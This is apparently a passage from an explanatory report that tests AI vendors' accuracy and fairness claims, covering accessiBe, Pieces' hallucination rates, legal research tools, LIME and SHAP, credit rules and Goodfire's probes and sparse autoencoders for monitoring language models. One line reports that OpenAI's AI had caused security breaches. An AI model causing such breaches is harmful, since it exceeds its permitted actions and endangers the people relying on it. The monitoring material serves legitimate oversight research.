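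The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*, listed problems people had found on sites that used accessiBe's plug-in. The alt text for a picture of filet mignon was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A reservation form trapped keyboard users, who could not move to another month. On a mortgage calculator, a screen reader spoke the word "text" where sighted visitors saw a down payment of 20 percent.

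These examples help explain why an automated check can't establish full compliance. Software can easily find an image with no alt text, but it has much more trouble judging whether existing text serves the image's purpose. A scan for missing descriptions would therefore pass the brown bread example. At the level that most laws and policies use, a site must also meet every applicable criterion out of 50, so a tool that tests 49 of them perfectly still can't certify the site. *Evaluating Web Accessibility Overview*, from W3C, which publishes the guidelines, states that "no tool alone can determine if a site meets accessibility standards".

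Estimates of the tools' coverage depend on whether they count criteria or failures. *InterA11y* (2026) cites an analysis by Fischer and colleagues in which widely used checkers together covered only a sixth of the WCAG criteria. *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites estimates that scanners reliably detect about 30 to 57 percent of the failures on real websites. Both can be right, because common failures such as missing alt text probably fall under the criteria that software tests best. Vendors have reason to prefer the higher figures. On either measure, a clean scan leaves many possible failures unchecked, and a plug-in cannot confirm that it has fixed a fault it cannot detect.

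AI agents that open menus, press keys and look at images should narrow this gap, and current models can distinguish a picture of steak from one of bread. But someone still has to measure how much these agents miss. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) describes agents for 39 of the 50 criteria, but its main test contained actual violations for only 15, so nobody yet knows whether the agents would catch violations of the rest. A vendor that compared such agents with expert human testers on every criterion might one day be able to honestly make a claim like accessiBe's.

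accessiBe had some evidence of its own, and it pointed the wrong way. The FTC alleged that the company's testers had manually checked websites running accessWidget and found errors on nearly all of them. If so, the company did not merely lack support for its advertising. It held results that contradicted it.

The FTC also accused accessiBe of disguising advertisements as independent reviews. accessiBe paid $1,900 for a favourable review on the site Webdesigner Depot and approved the text before publication. It paid $850 for another article, on uxplanet.org. The company or its agents sometimes asked publishers not to disclose that the pieces were sponsored. Webdesigner Depot added a small note at the end of its review only after readers complained. accessiBe also hired a marketing firm to produce similar reviews and push criticism lower in Google's search results. A small business that tried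 to check accessiBe's claims by reading reviews could therefore have relied on reviews that accessiBe had paid for.

The FTC announced the settlement in January 2025 after a 5–0 vote and later finalized it. accessiBe had to pay $1 million, which the agency may use for refunds. The company claimed on its home page to be trusted by 167,743 businesses, so the payment equals about $6 for each. The order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence to support the claim. Ferguson supported the performance charge but took no position on whether site owners are responsible for outside pages, such as a separate booking service, where accessWidget does not run.

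accessiBe admitted nothing. In its *FTC Settlement Statement* it called the allegations largely the product of "outdated information and flawed testing methodologies", and noted that the FTC had not disputed its ability to make sites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. In a longer reply, *Our response to the FTC settlement*, the company added that it and its outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors.

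Websites and plug-ins do change, so a fault from 2021 may well have disappeared by 2025, and the FTC's findings do not show how accessWidget performs today. The point about disability law is also correct, but accessiBe had advertised WCAG compliance too, which was the claim the FTC challenged. Neither reply addresses the company's own manual tests.

In the longer reply, accessiBe also boasts that no customer has lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support its site's accessibility. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because a customer that pays to settle a lawsuit has not lost it. Later in the reply, accessiBe offers manual audits and other expert services that "go where automation can't". These services are sensible to sell, but they are hard to reconcile with the company's old promise of full compliance through automation.

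### Pieces and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. A hallucination in such a summary could be a mention of a drug the patient never took. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 (also 0.001 percent).

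In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found Pieces' metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's product, and the state thought the metrics might have deceived the hospitals about the product's safety.

To see how much such a rate depends on definitions, suppose reviewers check 10,000 summaries of 50 sentences each and find one mistake in each of 200 summaries. Four of the mistakes are severe, meaning they could have changed a patient's treatment.

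| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10,000 summaries | 2 in 100 |
| The 4 severe ones | 10,000 summaries | 1 in 2,500 |
| The 4 severe ones | 500,000 sentences | 0.8 in 100,000 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. A hospital that read this as the rate per summary would underestimate the risk fiftyfold. If each patient gets a new summary every day, someone who stays ten days has roughly a 1 in 250 chance of getting at least one with a severe error. This example is illustrative, and Pieces may have calculated its rate quite differently.

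Someone must also decide what counts as severe, and whether an omission counts as a hallucination. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no false sentences. The settlement's definition of a hallucination, which the law firm Kelley Drye quotes in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, covers output that is "incorrect or misleading". That would probably include the missing allergy, but a vendor's own definition might not.

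Under the agreement, if Pieces advertises such metrics, it must either clearly disclose what they mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years and involves no payment. Disclosure is a modest remedy but a good one here, because a hospital that knows the denominator can convert the rate into a measure it cares about.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which Texas can cancel after a year if Pieces asks. Troutman Pepper (2024), another law firm, notes that the settlement itself records the company's denial. "Likely inaccurate" is also a weaker finding than "false", and no court tested it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the settlement who was right about the rate,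 but they can work out how much checking would have been needed to verify it.

### How many checks a low rate needs

If a vendor checks n outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate p could still be above zero. If the checks are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5 percent. Solving e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05 gives pn of about 3, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

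For a rate below 1 in 100,000, 3/n must be at most 1/100,000, so the vendor needs about 300,000 checked outputs with no severe errors. If comparing a summary with the patient's record takes five minutes, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time reviewer. If the reviewers find one error, the requirement rises to about 474,000 outputs. If they notice only 80 percent of severe errors, the vendor needs 375,000 checked outputs even if they find none.

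A vendor could make the task easier by counting sentences, since 300,000 sentences come to only 6,000 summaries at 50 sentences each. But sentences in the same summary draw on the same patient's record, so their errors will tend to cluster. The checks are therefore not independent, and the real bound is looser than 3/n.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. These support a low error rate only to the extent that somebody checked them against the patient records. A busy doctor who overlooks an invented diagnosis does not report it, so a vendor that relies on error reports will count that summary as correct.

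Smaller tests are still worth doing. If a vendor checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could say that its severe error rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. A hospital might be quite happy with that rate, and it would have a much better reason to believe the claim.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Vendors of AI legal research tools made similar promises to lawyers, and in this case outside researchers ran a test. These tools search a database of real cases and statutes and then write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Casetext advertised that this method was "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters promised to avoid them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

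*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and co-authors, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes the first preregistered test of such tools. The researchers fixed their plan in advance, so they could not drop awkward questions after seeing the answers. They asked each tool more than 200 legal questions, including some that rested on a false premise, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

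The LexisNexis tool and the two Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, hallucinated more often. Retrieval helps because it gives the model real documents to work from, but the model can still retrieve the wrong case or misread the right one.

A test of 200 questions can refute a claim of no hallucinations, but it is far too small to establish a very low error rate. Even with a perfect score, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, by the 3/n rule. If a tool fails on 17 percent of the 200 questions, the true rate on questions like these is probably between about 12 and 22 percent, allowing for sampling error. Outsiders with access to the product can therefore disprove an extreme claim with far fewer questions than a vendor would need to support it.

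LexisNexis replied that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers. A link can lead to a genuine case that does not support the sentence beside it, which the researchers would have counted as a hallucination and LexisNexis would not. The company's narrow promise may have been true, but a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement is likely to expect more than a working link to a real case.

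Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests had shown about 90 percent accuracy on the kinds of question its customers ask. Some of the study's questions were deliberately hard, so this is a fair objection to treating its rates as everyday error rates. It is a weak defence of the advertising, because it still means that about one answer in ten is wrong.

Readers can see the numerator and denominator behind the study's rates, which they can't do in the dispute about Pieces. The rates apply to the versions tested in 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and today's legal tools may do far better, but a vendor that wants credit for improvement should publish a new test.

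### Enforcement since the settlements

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. The order had been in force for about a year of the usual 20. The case concerned the risk that customers would use the tool to post fake reviews, not Rytr's claims about its performance, so the reversal is weak evidence that the agency has lost interest in false accuracy claims.

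There is better evidence that it has not. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders over claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service whose sellers advertised that it could target people using conversations their devices picked up. PolicyRisk's *AI Content Firm Settles FTC Claims* had listed the proposed settlements with CMG Media and MindSift earlier in the year. These orders bind only the companies they name, so a rival of Workado that quotes an accuracy figure from tests on the wrong kind of text can continue doing so until a regulator opens a new case.

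## LIME and SHAP as evidence of fairness

A reviewer with enough time could check Pieces' error rate by comparing its summaries with patients' records. Explanations of a model's decisions are harder to check, because there is usually no record of the model's actual reasons to compare them with. Organisations nevertheless now widely treat tools that produce such explanations as evidence that their AI behaves responsibly, according to Huang and Hooker, two academics who study insurance pricing.

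LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known explanation methods. Both produce feature attributions, and both can do so without access to a model's internals, by changing its inputs and recording how its output changes.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs near one case. Suppose Tamarind, the invented résumé screener, gives a résumé 80 points out of 100. LIME makes perhaps 5,000 copies of the résumé with random words missing and runs Tamarind on each copy. It then finds a simple formula that approximates those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation is the number of points the formula adds or subtracts for each word, which might be 9 added for "manager" and 6 subtracted for "part-time".

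Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to explain and L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs on the altered copies. π sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original, and Ω penalises formulas that are too long for a person to read.

LIME uses a simple formula to approximate a model near a single case, much as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve. But someone has to choose how large an area the formula covers, and some models curve sharply even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may then be no faithful explanation of this simple kind. They added that the software can estimate how well the formula fits and show the user the result. Buyers should look for that estimate, since a chart from a poor fit looks just like a chart from a good one.

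### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's output for an applicant and its output for a reference applicant among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the reference applicant, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each switch. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages each input's contribution over all possible orders.

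For input i out of n inputs, the average is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to evaluate, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

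A hypothetical lender's model approves an applicant only if she has a steady job (x₁ = 1) and no missed payments (x₂ = 1), so f = x₁ · x₂. An applicant who meets both conditions gets an output of f(1, 1) = 1. The table shows two explanations of her approval, each relative to a different reference applicant.

| Reference (x₁, x₂) | If x₁ switches first | If x₂ switches first | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
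|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): no steady job, missed payments | x₁ adds 0, then x₂ adds 1 | x₂ adds 0, then x₁ adds 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0): steady job, missed payments | x₁ adds 0, then x₂ adds 1 | x₂ adds 1, then x₁ adds 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows show the same model and applicant, and both explanations are correct. When the applicant is compared with someone who has neither a steady job nor a good payment record, the difference in their results is attributed to both factors. When she is compared with someone who also has a steady job, the whole difference is attributed to her payment record. If a dashboard shows only the attributions, the reader cannot tell which comparison produced them.

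Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit for a prediction among the inputs satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the credits must add up to the full gap between the prediction and the baseline. The proof applies only after somebody has decided what it means for an input to be absent, although it can make SHAP sound like the uniquely correct explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of deciding this and concluded that the results differ enough to make the uniqueness proof "meaningless".

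That criticism is a little harsh, since the proof does rule out other ways of dividing the credit once the reference is fixed, but there are many references to choose from. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested eight versions of the method. Some compare the applicant with one fixed case, such as a row of zeros or the average applicant. Others draw the missing values at random from past data, or only from people who resemble the applicant. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes a single reference case as perhaps the easiest to understand, but adds that which case to use is still a crucial question.

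### Why zero credit for race does not establish fairness

A hypothetical lender's model uses only an applicant's postcode. It accepts everyone in area A and rejects everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants from one racial group, 800 live in area A, compared with 400 of 1,000 from another group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Live in area A, so accepted | 800 | 400 |
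| Selection rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SHAP credit for race | 0 | 0 |

Group 2 gets loans at half the rate of Group 1, an impact ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The chart still shows no contribution from race because the model never receives race as an input. Nobody has tampered with the chart, and the vendor can truthfully tell the lender that race played no direct part in any decision.

Adding race to the data as a column that the model ignores doesn't solve the problem. Versions of SHAP that draw the missing values independently of the applicant's other characteristics still assign race a value of zero. Versions that draw them from similar people can give race some credit, because race helps predict postcode. For a Group 1 applicant in area A, the output of 1 is 0.4 above the average of 0.6, and this kind of SHAP splits that 0.4 into 0.3 for postcode and 0.1 for race. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley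 value feature attributions* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an unused input got as much credit as a correlated input that the model used.

A careful analyst might treat that 0.1 as a warning that postcode and race are linked, but others might wrongly conclude that the model uses race. No analyst could work out from the 0.1 that the impact ratio is 0.5.

A model might also use race directly, and so give it a high attribution score, yet select both groups at the same rate. That could be illegal for other reasons, but a bias audit based on selection rates would not reveal it. Feature attribution describes which inputs a model relied on, while an impact ratio measures how groups fared. A low attribution score for race is some evidence that a model does not use race directly, but a list of the model's inputs would usually settle that question more simply.

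An impact ratio of 0.5 does not prove that the postcode model is unfair either. The lender might show that postcode predicts repayment well and that no other input would serve the same purpose with less effect on Group 2. It would need repayment records and tests of alternative models to show this. An explanation chart could at most draw attention to the postcode.

The vendor in the postcode example was honest, but Huang and Hooker report that companies can also make a model's explanations look fair while its decisions stay biased. Their research concerned a different type of chart, used in insurance pricing, and does not show how often companies do this. They recommend checking the model's outputs for real groups of customers, which would also reveal the problem with the postcode model.

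### What an attribution leaves out

Even when a model uses an input, its SHAP credit may not reveal how the model would respond to a change in that input. For example, two models that predict the risk of default from income alone might both put the risk at 30 percent for a reference applicant who earns $20,000 and at 20 percent for an applicant who earns $50,000. SHAP would credit income with a 10-point reduction in both. In one model, the risk keeps falling as income rises. In the other, it falls to its lowest point of 15 percent at $45,000 and then rises. A raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, even though SHAP gives the same explanation for both predictions.

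*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for any method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its credits add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own effect. The theorem covers SHAP, which meets both conditions, but not LIME.

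The theorem concerns someone who uses only an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near a case, such as risk rising with income or falling with it. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, a rule for flagging models in which risk rises does no better than random guessing. For example, if it correctly flags 90 percent of those models, it also wrongly flags at least 90 percent of the models in which risk falls.

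The proof assumes that inputs can vary continuously and that the model is flexible enough to behave nonlinearly between the reference input and the case being explained. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP explains linear models correctly. Real models may also behave better than the worst case, so the proof does not establish how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

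Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could reveal which way an input pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than chance in almost all the tests. LIME and some other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. This is strong evidence against using SHAP to answer "what if" questions about neural networks, but weaker evidence about the simpler models that many lenders use.

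For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model again. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful response more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. That is not much work for a computer. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues produced a LIME explanation from 5,000 runs in under three seconds on a laptop.

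### When explanation methods disagree

LIME and SHAP can give different answers, so a buyer may need to know how each one works. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

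The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, using several kinds of model. In one test, a neural network predicted whether criminal defendants were at high risk of reoffending. For ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. In a test on news articles, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of those words held the same position in both rankings.

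LIME and a common version of SHAP agreed more on images, where they shared about 95 percent of their top regions. Two explanations can also disagree and both be correct, as with the loan approval above. But a company that gives a customer "the reason" for a decision ought to know whether another standard method would have given a different one.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 practitioners (86 percent) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. This suggests that there was no accepted procedure, but the sample is too small to measure how common the problem is.

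One possible response is to train models so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), written partly by researchers at Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring software, takes this approach. It could spare users some confusion, but agreement between methods is not evidence of fairness. For example, LIME and SHAP would both show that race was not an input to the postcode model.

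### Whether explanations improve decisions

A vendor might reply that explanations need not be perfect if they help people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and so had a commercial interest in good results. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from four public datasets and one set of real financial transactions. In each review, they saw the model's score alone or with one of eight versions of a SHAP-style explanation, and they did not know which version they were seeing.

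None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Three clearly increased confidence, raising the odds of a more confident answer by about half. This is worrying because an analyst who is more confident but no more accurate may be slower to question the model's mistakes.

The study has limits. According to its summary, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but one version of the explanations had almost no effect on it. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. If analysts are right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, the published margin of error for the version that uses a row of zeros as its reference allows for accuracy from about 68 to 82 percent. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but a vendor that advertises one should have to demonstrate it.

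In the same study, the version with the all-zero reference scored highest on one standard test that researchers use to grade how faithful explanations are to the model, but participants were especially likely to find it confusing. A vendor that cites a high faithfulness score has therefore not shown that its customers will understand the charts.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people made judgements with help from AI. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they tried to spot deceptive writing, but explanations hardly helped when they judged whether a review was positive or negative. This is probably because people can already judge the tone of a review quite well but are much worse at spotting lies, so explanations can add more there.

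This makes it hard to generalise from one product to another. Learning that Tamarind gives weight to relevant experience may not help a hiring manager, but learning that it penalises career gaps might. None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people notice discrimination, which a vendor would need to show if it sold explanations for that purpose.

### Governments' recommendations

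Some governments have also recommended these methods. In *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 AI governance tools in detail, from countries including Australia, Canada, Ghana, Singapore and the United States. They defined such tools broadly, to include practical guidance and questionnaires as well as software.

The review found "faulty fixes" in 38 percent of the tools, or about seven of the 18. According to VentureBeat, such a tool might lack normal software quality checks or include measurement methods "shown to be unsuitable" outside their original use. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that six of the 18 mentioned SHAP, LIME or both. Kaye and Dixon objected that these methods usually explain one output rather than a whole model, and can mislead when the model is complex.

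Their concern is well founded, given the findings of Bilodeau and colleagues and others. But the 38 percent figure counts tools that merely referred to a disputed method, not tools that failed a test. A government guide that recommends SHAP as proof of fairness deserves criticism, but mentioning it as a debugging aid may be good advice. The objection about single outputs is also not quite decisive, since Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining each case in a representative set. That gives a broader picture of the model, although it still does not count how many people from each group the model accepts.

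Kaye and Dixon also found 15 entries in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools that used or referred to SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool. She said it was working on a way for outsiders to report problems with particular tools. That would be more useful than the catalogue's disclaimer, because a buyer who reads that the OECD has not vetted a tool still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

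### Debugging

LIME and SHAP are much more useful to engineers looking for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a model to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 percent accurate on messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The model had learned a quirk of the data that would not carry over to other messages.

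The accuracy test missed this fault because the test messages had the same quirk. An explanation exposed it because someone reading the chart knew that "Posting" should not matter. Similarly, an explanation might show that a hospital's model relies on patients' ID numbers.

Errors in explanations matter less in debugging. An engineer who suspects the word "Posting" can delete it from the messages, retrain the model and see what happens. If LIME's explanation was wrong, she has lost an afternoon's work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks on a model. The problem arises when a vendor skips the follow-up test and presents the chart itself as the result.

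The same approach could help with fairness. In an earlier example, Tamarind's vendor removed career gaps. A chart might have led the vendor to them, but the evidence of improvement would still be the rise in the impact ratio for women.

### Reasons for credit refusals

Attribution is also a reasonable starting point for explaining a credit refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn an applicant down. In the first attribution example, missed payments and low income accounted for 17 of the 20 points of extra default risk, so the lender could list those two as its main reasons. Attribution is better suited to this task than to proving fairness, because the lender is explaining one decision about one person.

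The reasons given for a refusal still depend on the choice of reference. If the refused applicant and the average applicant both earn $40,000, comparing them attributes none of the refusal to income. If the average approved applicant earns $60,000, a comparison with that average could make low income one of the main reasons. A lender should be able to defend its choice of reference, and should check important reasons by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. It should also be careful about presenting reasons as advice, because the same attribution can come from a model in which a higher income would help the applicant or from one in which it would hurt.

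The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, has published guidance on the letters lenders send when they refuse credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency took the position that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify why they had refused someone. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that ticking a reason on its sample form was enough only if the reason was specific and was a principal reason for the decision. A vendor could cite these documents to sell explanation software, but neither made an attribution chart proof that the stated reasons were right.

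In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular, the guidance that most directly addressed complex algorithms, along with 66 other guidance documents. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and from Regulation B, the rule that implements it. A lender that tells applicants "the algorithm decided" therefore still takes a legal risk.

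The CFPB has since also changed Regulation B, through a rule in effect since 21 July 2026. The rule does not change the section on refusal letters, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. But it drops the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be illegal because of its effect on a protected group. The agency now says the Act prohibits neutral criteria only when a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

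The postcode lender would benefit from this change. Under the old rule, an impact ratio of 0.5 could have led the CFPB to ask whether postcode met a legitimate business need and whether a less harmful alternative would have worked. Under the new rule, the agency would need evidence that the lender chose postcode to exclude Group 2. The vendor's chart would show zero credit for race whether or not the lender had that intent, so it could not support a claim that the lender was innocent.

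The legal position could change again, because the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. NCLC points out that people can still bring claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. A lender in New York would therefore still need to compare its acceptance rates for the two groups, whatever its explanation software showed.

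## Interpretability products for language models

LIME and SHAP explain a model from its inputs and outputs. Some vendors instead sell interpretability tools, which examine the numbers a language model computes between its input and its output. A company might buy such a tool to find out why its chatbot invents refund policies, to get an alert when it does, or to change the model so that it does so less often.

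### What Goodfire promises

Goodfire, founded in 2024, is one of the most prominent vendors. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff tried to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. This interest shows that there is demand for such tools, but it is not evidence of how well they work.

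Goodfire's main product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes and sparse autoencoders, both explained below, among Silico's tools. Businesses pay $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost seven figures.

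Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page for Silico as of May 2026, invited customers to "See inside every prediction" and to "diagnose failures before they occur in production". No set of tests could establish the first promise, because it covers every prediction. The company's home page at the time, *Understand and debug your AI model*, also reported that Goodfire had cut a language model's hallucinations by 58 percent, at roughly a ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using another language model as a judge. This claim about a past result is much better, because someone could check it. But the home page left out the starting rate, so a reader could not tell whether hallucinations fell from 20 percent to 8.4 percent or from 2 percent to 0.84 percent.

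Other statements describe research aims, such as Goodfire's stated mission to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI". No sensible buyer would treat that as a specification. The home page's line that Silico lets customers build models "with the precision of written software" is harder to classify, because a buyer could easily read it as a promise. Yet AI Engineer, which runs conferences, described software-style guarantees as an aspiration in its notes on a 2025 demonstration of Ember, Goodfire's earlier product. In the demonstration, a Goodfire employee inspected and changed one particular failure.

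### How a linear probe works

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, which the next layer uses. These numbers are the model's activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one that detects requests for help with fraud, a developer might collect 1,000 fraudulent requests and 1,000 innocent ones, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at one layer. A standard statistical method then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new request, the probe computes

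p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Since a request contains many tokens, the developer must also decide how to combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the maximum.

Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. But a probe detects only what its developer thought to look for, and it needs labelled examples.

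### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labelled examples. It rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. In symbols, with f a function that sets small values to zero,

z = f(xW₁ + b₁) and x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

where z holds the features and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

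‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The left-hand term measures reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₀ counts the active features. A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features. One of the SAEs tested in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has about 131,000 features, of which around ten are active on a typical token.

Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or legal language. The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it. An engineer can then monitor the feature, or set it to a high value while the model writes, which is called steering. Turning up a Golden Gate Bridge feature should make the model mention the bridge.

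### AxBench

Ember used SAEs, and Goodfire advertised that steering lets customers "shape exactly how an AI model thinks and responds". *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for the same tasks, using two of Google's open Gemma models and 500 concepts, all drawn from the labels of the SAE features.

In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts containing a concept from texts without it. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model graded the responses from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A response that failed completely on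 any of these got 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

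The two SAE rows are the most useful for a buyer. Detection was poor when the researchers relied on the features' labels. When they used labelled examples to pick the feature that worked best, the same SAEs did nearly as well as a probe. The labels therefore caused much of the poor detection, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. But a customer who has labelled examples can train a probe instead.

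Counting words also worked well, which suggests that the detection test was fairly easy. A language model wrote the texts on request and probably used obvious vocabulary.

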